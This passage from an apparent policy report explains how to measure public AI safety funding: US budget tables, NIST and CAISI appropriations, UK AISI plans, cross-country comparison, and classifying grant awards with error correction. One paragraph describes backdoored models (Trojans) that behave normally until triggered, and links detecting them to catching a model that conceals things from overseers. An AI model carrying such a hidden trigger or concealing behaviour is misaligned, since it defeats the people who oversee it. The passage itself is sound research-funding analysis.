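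Comparing figures from different budget stages can reverse the direction of a change. In the National Science and Technology Council's 2024 edition, the AI component area fell 7 per cent, from $1,914.2 million in actual budget authority for 2023 to $1,789.0 million enacted for 2024. When the council published the actual figure for 2024, it was $2,158.7 million, 13 per cent above the 2023 actual. The Department of Energy's row alone rose from $157.7 million to $291.6 million. Agencies may have changed what they counted as AI in the meantime, so some of the 13 per cent could be reclassification.

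Analysts can't reliably estimate spending by scaling up budget requests, because agencies sometimes receive less than they request. NIST asked for $84.8 million in the AI component area for 2025, double its 2024 level, and ended up with $47.1 million. Treating that request as spending would have greatly overstated the growth in safety-relevant work at the agency that matters most. The cleanest series uses only the actual figures from each edition, which means waiting more than a year for each new number.

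Supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular annual bills and often for one year, cause the second false change. The council listed them in separate rows until 2024, but the 2026 edition includes them in the totals and mentions them in footnotes. This has a large effect on the figures for the Department of War, excluding DARPA.

| $ million, AI component area | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 proposed |
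|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| Without supplemental funds | 359.4 | 329.9 | 340.3 |

In the printed figures, the department's AI research funding rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 21 per cent. Without a single supplemental sum of $100 million, it falls by 8 per cent and then rises by 3 per cent. The row that includes the $100 million gives the department's total, while the row without it is a better guide to whether the department's regular commitment to AI research changed.

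The footnotes need checking too. In the 2024 edition, they list $47.5 million of supplemental AI funding for the FDA in 2023 and $4.9 million in 2024. The 2026 edition lists the same two amounts one year later, in 2024 and 2025. One of the editions may have misdated them. A series that took its 2023 figure from the 2024 edition and its 2024 figure from the 2026 edition would probably count the $47.5 million twice.

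The third false change is the largest. According to NITRD, its AI figures began with the fiscal 2020 budget request and at first covered only nondefence agencies. Federal Budget IQ pointed out at the time that the fiscal 2023 edition, published in November 2022, was the first to include all unclassified defence programmes. The total request for computing research rose from $7.8 billion to $9.6 billion.

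The National Science and Technology Council explained this $1.8 billion in two ways in the same document. In the budget section, it said the increase resulted from the Defense Department and DARPA reporting their AI figures that year. In the covering letter to Congress, the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, wrote that the increase emphasised the administration's commitment to "robust, safe, secure, and privacy-preserving machine learning". Someone who read only the letter would have wrongly attributed the increase to policy rather than to a change in reporting.

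The new figures came out on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An analyst looking for ChatGPT's effect on federal research would find a jump in the data at this break, but ChatGPT did not cause it.

The council's new edition includes defence figures for 2021 and 2022, so a series that uses it for those years avoids the worst of the problem. However, Federal Budget IQ warned that the 2022 totals still lacked complete defence reporting. It put the 2023 increase at $1.0 billion and thought better reporting explained some of that too.

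### The fiscal 2026 text for NIST

The NITRD tables record what agencies report. For NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, readers can compare those reports with the appropriations text, which records what Congress told the agency to do.

The text of the act doesn't identify NIST's AI funding. As printed in the Congressional Record, it gives NIST $1,249.2 million for scientific and technical research and doesn't mention AI in any of the NIST paragraphs. It reserves $405.3 million of that for local projects requested by members of Congress, leaving about $844 million for everything else. Although the act specifies even a $5,000 limit on NIST's spending on official receptions, CAISI, which gets up to $10 million, appears only in the explanatory statement.

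That statement sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and a maximum of $10 million for CAISI. Elsewhere, the act sets minimums, maximums and exact amounts.

| Wording | Example from fiscal 2026 | Spending that complies |
|---|---|---|
| "shall be for" | Manufacturing advice centres, $175 million | exactly $175 million |
| "not less than" | Trade enforcement against China, $16.4 million | $16.4 million or more |
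| "not to exceed" | NIST official receptions, $5,000 | $0 to $5,000 |
| "no less than" | NIST's AI research, $55 million | $55 million or more |
| "up to" | CAISI, $10 million | $0 to $10 million |

Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) correctly describes a minimum for NIST's existing AI programmes and an allowance for CAISI. A dataset should do the same and record a range for each item until NIST's operating plan provides a figure. The quoted wording does not make clear whether CAISI's money is part of the $55 million or additional to it, which affects the total.

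A floor raises spending only if the agency would otherwise have spent less, and the $55 million floor probably changed little. Across both NITRD tables, NIST reported $55.5 million of AI research for 2025, and the president proposed $54.1 million for 2026. If the negotiators were counting the same activities, the floor roughly maintained the 2025 level and added less than $1 million to the president's request. If they were counting only the AI component area, for which the president requested $47.8 million, the floor added about $7 million. Neither reading suggests that NIST received $55 million of new money for AI.

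The floor could still have protected the money. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, agencies may not cut or redirect money for any activity listed in the statement unless the committees agree first. NIST would therefore have had trouble moving the $55 million to quantum research, for example, halfway through the year. CAISI has less protection because its figure is a ceiling, which sets no minimum.

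Ceilings are also a poor measure of change. If NIST gave CAISI $7 million one year and $10 million the next, both under a $10 million ceiling, CAISI's budget would grow by 43 per cent, but a series based on the text would show no change. If the fiscal 2027 bills raised the ceiling and NIST kept CAISI at $10 million, the series would show an increase that never took place.

The word "expand" in the statement could also mislead. The $10 million is meant to "expand" NIST's AI efforts through CAISI, but CAISI's funding was flat.

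The act makes NIST's research money available "until expended", so part of the fiscal 2026 sum could pay for work that NIST commissions in 2027 or later. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* provides enacted totals for whole accounts back to fiscal 2017. These totals count only new appropriations, so they don't subtract earlier money that Congress took back.

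### Defence and classified programmes

DARPA and the rest of the Department of War accounted for $753.8 million, or nearly a third, of the AI component area in fiscal 2025. That figure covers only unclassified programmes. The NITRD tables name some of the programmes but give little indication of how much of the money goes to safety.

In the National Science and Technology Council's 2024 edition, DARPA expected its spending in the AI component area to fall by $32.8 million in 2025 because five programmes were finishing. Two of them relate to safety. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt with inputs designed to fool an AI system, so it fits the middle definition. Assured Autonomy fits the broad one. The other three covered teamwork between people and machines, software certification and common-sense reasoning.

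The $32.8 million is the net change in DARPA's whole row, after any new programmes had offset part of the loss, so it does not show what the two safety programmes cost. GARD also received money in the data-analysis component area, so its cost was spread over two rows. An analyst would have to look up the cost of each programme in DARPA's own budget documents.

DARPA's row rose slightly, from $322.3 million in 2024 to an estimated $323.9 million in 2025, so other work had filled the gap left by GARD. That work may have been more safety research or something unrelated, so the nearly flat total is compatible with either a large increase in safety research or its near disappearance. Treating the end of GARD as a cut would also be a mistake, because DARPA described the programme as complete.

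The amount in DARPA's row fell by 21 per cent, from $412.0 million in 2021 to the 2025 estimate, while federal AI research grew. Those figures don't show whether safety research also fell.

Safety spending is harder still to find at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. IARPA takes part in NITRD but has no row in the budget tables. The National Science and Technology Council's 2022 edition lists one relevant IARPA programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, which it ran with NIST, but gives no amount for it. A Trojan is a hidden flaw planted in a model, which behaves normally until a particular input triggers the flaw. Learning to detect Trojans is security research, and it is close to the problem of finding out whether a model is concealing something from its overseers.

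If a programme was funded but the amount is unknown, a dataset should record "amount unknown" rather than zero. Classified research should be recorded the same way, because the public tables provide no upper bound on its funding and no lower bound above zero. Every total based on those tables should be labelled "unclassified".

Published budgets can mislead attribution when work moves between public and classified programmes. If the government responded to an AI-driven cyberattack by moving model testing from NIST into a classified programme and doubling its budget, the published figures would show a cut. The figures are least reliable for security incidents, which are the events most likely to prompt such a move and the ones for which people will most want to use the figures.

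## Comparing the budgets of national AI safety and security institutes

A dedicated institute's budget is easier to measure than a whole government's spending on AI safety research. The institute's purpose is already known, so nobody has to separate safety research from a larger AI budget, and at best one line in an official table gives the whole sum. Comparing institutes across countries is harder, because governments announce different kinds of figures for bodies that do different work.

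### How much of Britain's £240 million was new

AISI has the clearest budget line, with £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. DSIT described both the £66 million, two months before the spending review (DSIT, 2025), and the £240 million total, in its annual report (DSIT, 2026), as "continued investment" in the institute. The total was easy to mistake for new money when it came out in June 2025, because DSIT had not yet published the yearly figures. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a law firm's briefing, called AISI a "winner" of the review.

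Keeping AISI at £66 million a year for four more years would have cost £264 million, £24 million more than planned. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for the final year would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real-terms cut of 16 per cent from £66 million. That is hard to reconcile with DSIT's note that the money maintains current operations, unless some of the 2025/26 spending was for one-off costs or AISI expected to become cheaper to run.

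The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October 2026 more than reverses the cut. If AISI spends it all by March 2030, its four-year total will be £360 million, which is £96 million above the standstill cost. That £96 million measures AISI's growth since 2025/26, but the effect of the October decision is the full £120 million, because without that decision the £60 million plan would presumably have stayed in place.

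All of these are plans, and DSIT warns that actual spending may differ. The National Audit Office (2025) reported that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25, or roughly 5 per cent of its budget. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, had a planned budget of £184 million for 2025/26. The spending chart in DSIT's annual report shows £152 million, 17 per cent less, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

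The same chart gives a separate figure for UK Shared Business Services, at only £10 million, but none for AISI, which is part of the department. Osborne Clarke had expected AISI to become an arm's-length body, a public organisation outside the department, which would probably have given it a separate figure like ARIA's. Without a figure for what AISI actually spent, it is uncertain whether its funding rose or fell. If AISI underspent in 2025/26 by the same proportion as ARIA, it spent about £55 million, and £60 million the next year would be a 10 per cent rise, not a 9 per cent cut.

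The next figures for AISI may also come from a different department. In September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) addressed the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". A reader who checks only DSIT's tables could wrongly conclude that AISI's funding had ended.

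### Converting headline figures to annual sums

Dividing a headline figure by the number of years it covers gives the planned annual budget for AISI, because DSIT planned the same amount for every year. Other lines in the same table vary widely from year to year. ARIA's £1,220 million averages £305 million a year, but the plan starts at £220 million and ends at £400 million, so the average overstates the first year by 39 per cent. Funding for the Office for Life Sciences rises to £286 million in 2027/28 and then falls to £146 million by 2029/30. An average is adequate for comparing what two countries have committed overall, but it hides changes within the period and so cannot show whether a government responded to an event.

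A missing or ambiguous time period causes bigger errors. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank briefing, lists AISI's funding as "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030". A reader could take that to mean £100 million spread over six years, or less than £17 million a year. Further down, the briefing describes an initial investment of over £100 million and a separate commitment to keep AISI's funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. DSIT later planned £60 million a year, more than three times what the first reading implies.

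The Centre for Future Generations gives an initial budget of €46.5 million for the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, but doesn't state how many years it covers. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024), a comparison by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, assumes five years, or €9.3 million a year. If the budget covered two years, it would be €23.3 million a year. The group disclosed its assumption, but the annual figure still depends on a guess, so leaving it blank is safer in a table that other people will copy.

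Converting totals to annual figures can also reverse a ranking. The Center for AI Policy compared the total sums that governments had announced and argued that the United States was spending less on its institute than its peers. Canada's total of C$50 million far exceeds the American $10 million. But Canada's money covers five years, or C$10 million a year, and a Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one, so the American institute had the larger annual budget. The group conceded that American funding would look better on an annual basis, though still "middling at best".

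The table below lists annual figures only where a source gives the period they cover. A blank cell means the sources discussed here contain no reliable figure, though the government may have published one elsewhere.

| Institute | Announced sum | Period | Annual equivalent | Stage of money | What it pays for | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (AISI), 2025 plan | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | Departmental plan | Model testing and safety research | Official table, DSIT |
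| Britain (AISI), 2026 addition | £120m | | | Budget announcement | Model testing, research and technical standards | Official press release, HM Treasury |
| United States (CAISI) | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Ceiling in report language | Model testing, research and standards | Official text quoted by Federal Budget IQ |
| Canada | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | C$10m | Budget announcement | | Secondary, 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
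| EU AI Office | €46.5m | | | Reallocated from existing budgets | Enforcing the AI Act, codes of practice and model testing | Secondary, 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan | | | | | Evaluation methods and research on standards | Secondary, 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
| South Korea | | | | | | |
| Singapore | S$50m | | | Set-up grant of 2022 | Testing, safer model design and tracing AI-generated content | Secondary, 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
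| India | | | | | | |
| Australia | | | | | | |
| China | | | | | | |

Only the British and American rows are good enough for comparing current budgets. The Canadian, European and Singaporean figures were at least two years old by late 2026, and a think tank collected them through desk research and interviews. The think tank left South Korea and Australia out of its analysis because neither had announced much detail at the time, and it described Japan's funding as "unclear".

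The figures also come from different stages of the funding process. Canada's is a budget promise, and the EU's is money moved from other work, so it may not have increased total spending. Singapore made its grant to a Digital Trust Centre in 2022, before the centre took on the role of a safety institute, and the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much of the money was left. The American figure was still not final well into the fiscal year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation dated 16 June, listed NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan as under review by the executive branch.

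### Regulation, computing and borrowed staff

Two institutes with equal budgets may do very different amounts of research. The EU AI Office is the clearest case, because it has to write codes of practice and enforce a law as well as evaluate models. According to the Centre for Future Generations, more than 104 days after its launch it had not hired a chief scientist or a head for its AI safety unit. Counting the whole €46.5 million as safety research would therefore seriously overstate its research spending. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it has no comparable enforcement costs, and British regulators pay for their AI work from other budgets. Until someone obtains a breakdown by unit, the EU sum belongs in a column for mixed spending.

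Computing has the opposite effect, since an institute may use a lot of it without the cost appearing in its budget. DSIT manages Britain's public pool of AI computing, the AI Research Resource, but included it in UKRI's budget in the 2025/26 allocations. The government has committed £1 billion to expand the pool twentyfold, according to DSIT's annual report. If AISI's researchers use those machines for free, the £66 million does not include the cost, whereas an institute that rents computing from a cloud company pays for it from its own budget.

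An analyst can value free computing by multiplying the number of chip-hours by their market price. If an institute used 3 million chip-hours in a year and a cloud company charged £2 for each, the computing would be worth £6 million, a tenth of AISI's planned annual budget. That value belongs in a separate column from the cash budget, because combining them would count the computing twice in a national total that also included the whole of UKRI.

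Companies can also provide computing. HM Treasury announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Counting the full £200 million would triple the lab's budget, but the credits are not public money and the companies may provide less. The companies probably valued the credits at the prices they charge customers, which could be well above what it costs them to run the models. If a comparison between countries includes credits at all, it should list them separately from government spending.

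An institute's budget can also leave out seconded staff, whose home employers keep paying some or all of their salaries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wanted talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. If ten of them came on loan from employers that kept paying them $300,000 each, their combined pay of $3 million would equal 30 per cent of CAISI's $10 million budget but less than 4 per cent of AISI's. Leaving out secondments distorts the figures for a small institute much more than for a large one.

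Shared staff can make an institute's budget overstate or understate what is spent on its work. According to the AI Security Institute, Jade Leung is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so whichever office pays her salary, some of her work is for the other. An institute's budget may also leave out building costs. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2024 that the American institute occupied a leaky building, and NIST's wider budget presumably covers the repairs.

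### Exchange rates and salaries

An analyst following one institute over time should use that institute's own currency. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted AISI's extra £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, a £60 million budget is $80.5 million. If the pound fell to $1.25 the next year, an unchanged budget would convert to $75 million, and a dollar series would show a 7 per cent cut.

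Changes in exchange rates can make a budget appear to grow. The Centre for Future Generations converted Singapore's 2022 grant of S$50 million to US$37 million. The Straits Times put the British £120 million at S$205.2 million, and Hürriyet Daily News gave the same sum in US dollars. At the exchange rate implied by those two figures, the Singapore grant is worth about US$39 million, an apparent increase of 6 per cent four years after it was awarded. A comparison between countries should convert every budget at the rate for a single date and state that date.

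Exchange rates also don't account for differences in what money buys. Economists usually correct for this with purchasing-power parities, which compare the price of the same basket of goods in each country. That basket mostly reflects what households and governments buy, so it is a poor guide for an organisation that mainly needs AI researchers and computing. Salaries vary a great deal between countries, even though chips cost roughly the same everywhere.

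Adjusting staff and computing costs separately is better. Suppose that an experienced researcher costs £150,000 a year to employ in London and $300,000 in the United States, and that AISI spends half of its £60 million on staff and half on computing. The £30 million for staff would pay for 200 researchers, who would cost $60 million at American salaries. The £30 million for computing converts at the exchange rate to about $40 million. An American institute would therefore need about $100 million to match AISI's budget, a quarter more than the $80 million given by simple conversion. These salaries and shares are invented, and a real adjustment would need each institute's pay scales and spending breakdown, so the unadjusted figure should always be shown with the adjusted one.

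### Is AISI's budget six times CAISI's, or eight?

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had "almost six times the funding of CAISI" and more than three times its staff. The official budget lines give a larger funding ratio. AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 is $80.5 million at October's exchange rate, or 8.1 times CAISI's $10 million.

The British and American financial years don't match, so the ratio depends on which British year is used. The first half of the American fiscal year 2026 fell in the British year 2025/26, when AISI had £66 million, and the second half fell in 2026/27. Adding half of each British year's budget gives £63 million ($84.5 million) and a ratio of 8.5. Using the £66 million alone gives a ratio of 8.9.

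The difference from "almost six" probably comes from the figure used for CAISI's budget. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that it said was split across two years. AISI's £66 million, converted to dollars, is 5.9 times that amount, which fits "almost six". If the article had used $10 million, the same ratio would have required an AISI budget under £45 million, well below any figure in DSIT's plan.

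Whether to include the loan depends on the ratio's purpose. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described the money as an investment to support the institute's growth, including tools for testing AI models. It paid for work, so it belongs in a count of what CAISI could spend. But according to MeriTalk, since February 2024, five months before this award, the fund had required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment. If that minimum applied, at least $5 million must be repaid, so the lasting addition was at most $5 million, or $2.5 million a year over two years.

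| CAISI's funding | AISI at £60m | AISI at £63m | AISI at £66m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m, appropriation only | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| $12.5m, counting the part of the loan that need not be repaid | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| $15m, counting half of the loan | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

The figure of 8.5 is the best of these for comparing what the two governments chose to give their institutes in fiscal 2026, because it uses matching months and leaves out the loan that GSA announced in July 2024. It is also uncertain when CAISI used the loan. If it did so over the two years after the announcement, more than half could have been spent before fiscal 2026 began.

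Even 8.5 may be too low, because CAISI's $10 million is a maximum. If NIST gave CAISI only $7 million, the ratio would be 12. But some of the work that AISI does in Britain may be done elsewhere in NIST, which has at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Comparing AISI's budget with that whole amount would reduce the ratio to 1.5, though it would also include much work unrelated to advanced models. If AISI spends the extra £120 million announced in October evenly over the three years to March 2030 and CAISI stays at $10 million, AISI's budget will be about 13 times as large as CAISI's.

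If AISI has 8.5 times CAISI's budget and a little over three times its staff, it spends roughly two and a half times as much per person. Higher pay could explain part of the difference, but AISI probably also spends a larger share of its budget on computing and on grants to outside researchers. CAISI may also rely on staff and services that NIST pays for from other accounts, in which case the centre costs more to run than its $10 million budget.

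## Counting from individual grants and contracts

Federal budget tables don't separate safety from the rest of an agency's AI research, so an analyst has to count individual awards to find the safety share. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has a public award search that lists each grant's title, abstract and amount, so the analyst can pick out the safety grants and add them up.

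### From award records to an annual sum

The analyst starts by downloading the records. USAspending, the US government's spending website, covers grants and contracts across agencies, and NSF's award search has fuller descriptions of NSF's own grants. For Britain, Gateway to Research lists projects that UKRI funds. Ruan, Salatino and colleagues (2026) took titles, technical abstracts, funding values and lead organisations from it for *Research Entity Extraction and Topic Detection from UKRI Grant Proposals*. CORDIS, the European Commission's database, covers projects in the EU's research programmes. The download should include companies as well as universities, because companies received 23 per cent of US government AI grants in data to May 2023, according to CSET's *Spurring Science*.

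Some records contain too little text to classify. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) dropped 73 of its initial 8,715 NSF education awards because 41 had no abstract, 19 had fewer than 40 useful words and 13 described only administration. A count of funding needs to list such awards separately, because leaving them out would mean assuming that none of them concerns safety.

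Next, the analyst selects the AI awards. Selecting them by funding programme, as *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* did, is quick but misses safety work funded through a cybersecurity or robotics programme. The analyst can instead select awards by their text. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had a language model read 58,746 health research projects from fiscal 2025 and select those in which AI played a substantive part. It selected 9,363, or 15.9 per cent.

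The analyst then classifies each AI award as safety or not, using their chosen definition, and adds up the money by year. One grant can appear several times in USAspending, because the agency may add money or take some back, while Gateway to Research gives a value for the project. The analyst also needs a rule for spreading multiyear awards over time. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noticed that federal AI contracts were shifting from short experiments to multiyear deals. Since an agency can record a multiyear contract in full when it signs, that shift alone could look like a surge in spending.

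*National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (Coute, Toy and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to research on blood clots in veins, which NIH does not report as a category. A keyword search of NIH grants from 2015 to 2024 yielded 2,130 usable records, of which a language model using written criteria kept 1,114. Adjusted for inflation, funding rose from $42.0 million in 2015 to a peak of $73.0 million in 2021, and was $67.1 million in 2024.

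Only 24 of the 138 grants for 2024 were new, and the rest continued earlier awards. If AI safety grants followed the same pattern, a public warning that doubled the number of new grants in a year would raise the total number by only 17 per cent. Counting new awards separately would therefore make the effect of an event easier to detect.

### Why funding notices mention AI when spending records don't

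Selecting awards by their text fails if the text doesn't mention AI. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, found that this happens often. They studied 40,514 notices of funding opportunity from 2009 to 2024, in which US agencies explain a grant's purpose and invite applications. The notices came from Grants.gov, the government's grants portal, and excluded those from defence and intelligence agencies.

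They searched the full text of the notices for 13 terms from White House definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". They checked the 633 matching notices by hand and discarded those where the term was incidental, for instance in a standard appendix, which left 407. Of these, 298 funded AI work directly, including 124 for research and 108 for education and training. The other 109 mentioned AI only as a possible tool, as when the Centers for Disease Control proposed machine learning for identifying spina bifida. Very few of the examples they describe concern safety in the narrow sense. One is a 2024 State Department grant to reduce the risks of AI-enabled chemical design.

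Bateyko and Levy then looked for the same grants in shorter records. Only 68 of the 407 summaries on Grants.gov, or 17 per cent, contained any of the 13 terms. For fiscal 2024 they searched 31,508 USAspending transactions under the 55 programme codes attached to their AI notices. No transaction under 19 of those codes mentioned AI.

The main reason is that the documents have different purposes. Applicants need to know what an agency wants, so a notice explains the programme's aims at length and often gives examples. A spending record accounts for a payment, and its description may be a line of jargon. The Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials grants to reduce crime, and some officials bought cameras and used facial recognition on tenants. The department's spending records for those grants don't mention cameras or facial recognition.

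The gap doesn't prove that a third of these programmes spent money on AI without recording it. Where a notice only suggested AI, the winners may not have used it, and Bateyko and Levy also found that clerical errors put several notices under one code. Notices also can't replace spending records, because they usually give a range for the size of an award rather than the amount the agency paid. They are better for finding programmes. If a notice states that a programme is for AI safety, an analyst can count the awards under it even when the award descriptions are too short to classify.

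This would still leave out much basic research, because NSF and NIH run their own grant sites and the 40,514 notices don't include theirs. An analyst would have to collect NSF's calls for proposals separately. At a 2019 workshop that Mishra and colleagues summarised, Michael Page presented an estimate of US government AI investment that already combined transactions, solicitations and budgets.

### Keywords, trained classifiers and language models

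Keyword searches take little effort and anyone can repeat them, but they return a lot of irrelevant material. Bateyko and Levy discarded 36 per cent of their matches. In the blood-clot study, the language model rejected 48 per cent, even though the search terms were as specific as "pulmonary embolism". "Safety" is a much vaguer word, and many alignment grants may not contain it. As researchers adopt new terms, a fixed list of keywords can also miss more awards each year and make growth look slower than it was.

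A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. Ross (2026), in *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants*, trained one on more than 88,000 grants to predict NIH's official research categories, which NIH assigns only once a year. On 10,000 other grants, the classifier missed 7.8 per cent of the correct categories and had a false positive rate of 4.7 per cent. For very rare categories, it missed up to 15 per cent.

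AI safety has no comparable set of official labels. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, dealt with a similar problem for scientific papers by writing labelling rules, many of them based on keywords. It kept the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time and used them to label papers automatically as training data. A classifier trained this way may learn the rules' mistakes.

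A language model can work from a written definition without any labelled examples. Ruan and colleagues sorted 42 British grants into research topics. The topics were right for 38 grants (90.5 per cent) when a language model picked out the key terms, against 30 (71.4 per cent) with an older tool. With so few grants, the size of the advantage is uncertain. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization* (2025) used almost 60,000 publications and also found that language models did better than older trained classifiers, but the task involved only five broad fields.

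Finer distinctions are harder. In *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025), the topic a model chose matched a human reader's first choice for 52.5 per cent of 303 engineering abstracts. Accuracy rose to 75.9 per cent when any of several reasonable topics counted as correct. Distinguishing alignment from robustness is probably more like this task than like choosing among five fields.

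People still seem to agree with each other more than with the models. Coute and colleagues had two people classify all 163 grants from 2015, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.95. Adding the language model as a third reader lowered it to 0.71. A model's consistency also doesn't prove that its answers are right. In *Science or advocacy?*, repeated runs of one model had a kappa of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, but only 0.77 to 0.88 with individual reviewers. Agreement with the reviewers may be inflated, because they could see the model's answers.

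For AI safety awards, a language model with a written coding rule is the best of these methods, mainly because the labels needed to train a good classifier don't exist. Silva screened 69,290 papers with a short prompt, keeping any doubtful ones, and then used a detailed prompt only on the papers that remained. This cost about 81 per cent less than using the detailed prompt on every paper. But none of these studies measured accuracy on AI safety grants, so an analyst has to measure it, and small errors matter a great deal when the category is rare.

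### When safety awards are rare

Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 AI awards concern safety, and an analyst uses a classifier to find them. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it flags 160 of the safety awards and misses 40. Its specificity is 97 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 9,800 other awards, which is 294. Safety then appears to make up 4.5 per cent of awards (454 out of 10,000), when the true share is 2 per cent. Only 35 per cent of the flagged awards concern safety.

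These error rates are realistic. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* compared three researchers with six language models at choosing abstracts for literature reviews. The table applies some of the measured rates to the 10,000 awards.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Safety awards found, of 200 | Other awards flagged | Share of flags that are right |
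|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher "Charlie" | 77.5% | 95.5% | 155 | 441 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 39.3% | 200 | 5,949 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 89.6% | 182 | 1,019 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81.9% | 96.6% | 164 | 333 | 33% |

In the original test, 92.5 per cent of the abstracts that Sonnet 3.5 selected were relevant. The drop to 33 per cent is entirely due to relevant items being rarer here. They make up one in fifty of the awards, compared with about a third of the test abstracts, judging by the model's error rates. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a high score on a balanced test is a poor guide to how a classifier will do on a rare category.

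If the analyst knows the error rates, the true share is easy to recover. With *p* as the true share:

apparent share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0154 / 0.77, which is 0.02. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

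The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. At 98 per cent, the formula gives 326 safety awards. At 96 per cent it gives 71, and at 95 per cent it gives a negative number. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take a random sample of about 1,100 awards that don't concern safety.

Reading all 454 flagged awards takes less work, and is much like what Bateyko and Levy did when they checked all 633 of their matches. The reading removes the 294 mistakes and leaves 160 real safety awards. The analyst then divides 160 by the sensitivity of 80 per cent to get 200. If the sensitivity is really 70 or 90 per cent, the answer is 229 or 178, a much narrower range than before.

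Sensitivity is hard to measure, though. The 40 missed awards are scattered among 9,546 that the classifier didn't flag, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain about two missed awards. An analyst can do better by sampling more heavily from awards with borderline classifier scores, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sensitivity estimate should also account for safety awards lost earlier, when the AI awards were selected. If that selection catches 90 per cent of safety awards and the classifier catches 80 per cent of those, the overall sensitivity is 72 per cent.

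Misclassification can also hide a real change. If the true share rises from 2 to 3 per cent, a 50 per cent increase, the apparent share rises from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent, an increase of only 17 per cent. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* similarly warns that errors in coding mental health grants would probably make real associations harder to detect.

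A change in the error rates can do the opposite. After a well-known AI accident, applicants may add a sentence about safety to proposals on other subjects. If this lowers the specificity from 97 to 96 per cent, the apparent share rises to 5.5 per cent although the government funds the same work. An analyst who corrects that figure with the old specificity will report that the true share rose from 2 to 3.3 per cent. Analysts therefore have to estimate the error rates separately, using samples from before and after the event.

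### Correcting the money separately

The correction for the number of awards works for the amount of money only if errors are unrelated to award size. They may well be related, because a large research centre's abstract often covers many subjects and mentions safety in passing. The table uses invented amounts for the same 10,000 awards.

| | Awards | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, flagged | 160 | 60 |
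| Safety, missed | 40 | 40 |
| Other, flagged | 294 | 294 |
| Other, not flagged | 9,506 | 4,606 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **5,000** |

True safety spending is $100 million, or 2 per cent of the total, but the flagged awards add up to $354 million, or 7.1 per cent. Putting 7.1 per cent into the formula with error rates based on the number of awards gives 5.3 per cent, or $265 million, which is still far too high. The analyst needs error rates based on dollars instead. The classifier flagged $60 million of the $100 million in safety spending, a sensitivity of 60 per cent, and correctly left out $4,606 million of the other $4,900 million, a specificity of 94 per cent. With those rates, the formula gives 2 per cent.

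Real portfolios also differ in this way, but by less. The AI projects that Nananukul and Kejriwal identified received $675,129 on average, against $595,135 for other projects, so they made up 15.9 per cent of the projects but 17.7 per cent of the money.

Error rates in dollars are harder to estimate because a few large awards can dominate any sample. The simplest remedy is to read every large award, flagged or not, and apply the correction only to the small ones. Excluding the large awards would be worse, because a count of safety funding could then miss its biggest items. The study of mental health grants excluded centre grants, but this was reasonable for its purpose of keeping a consistent series.

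### What award data miss

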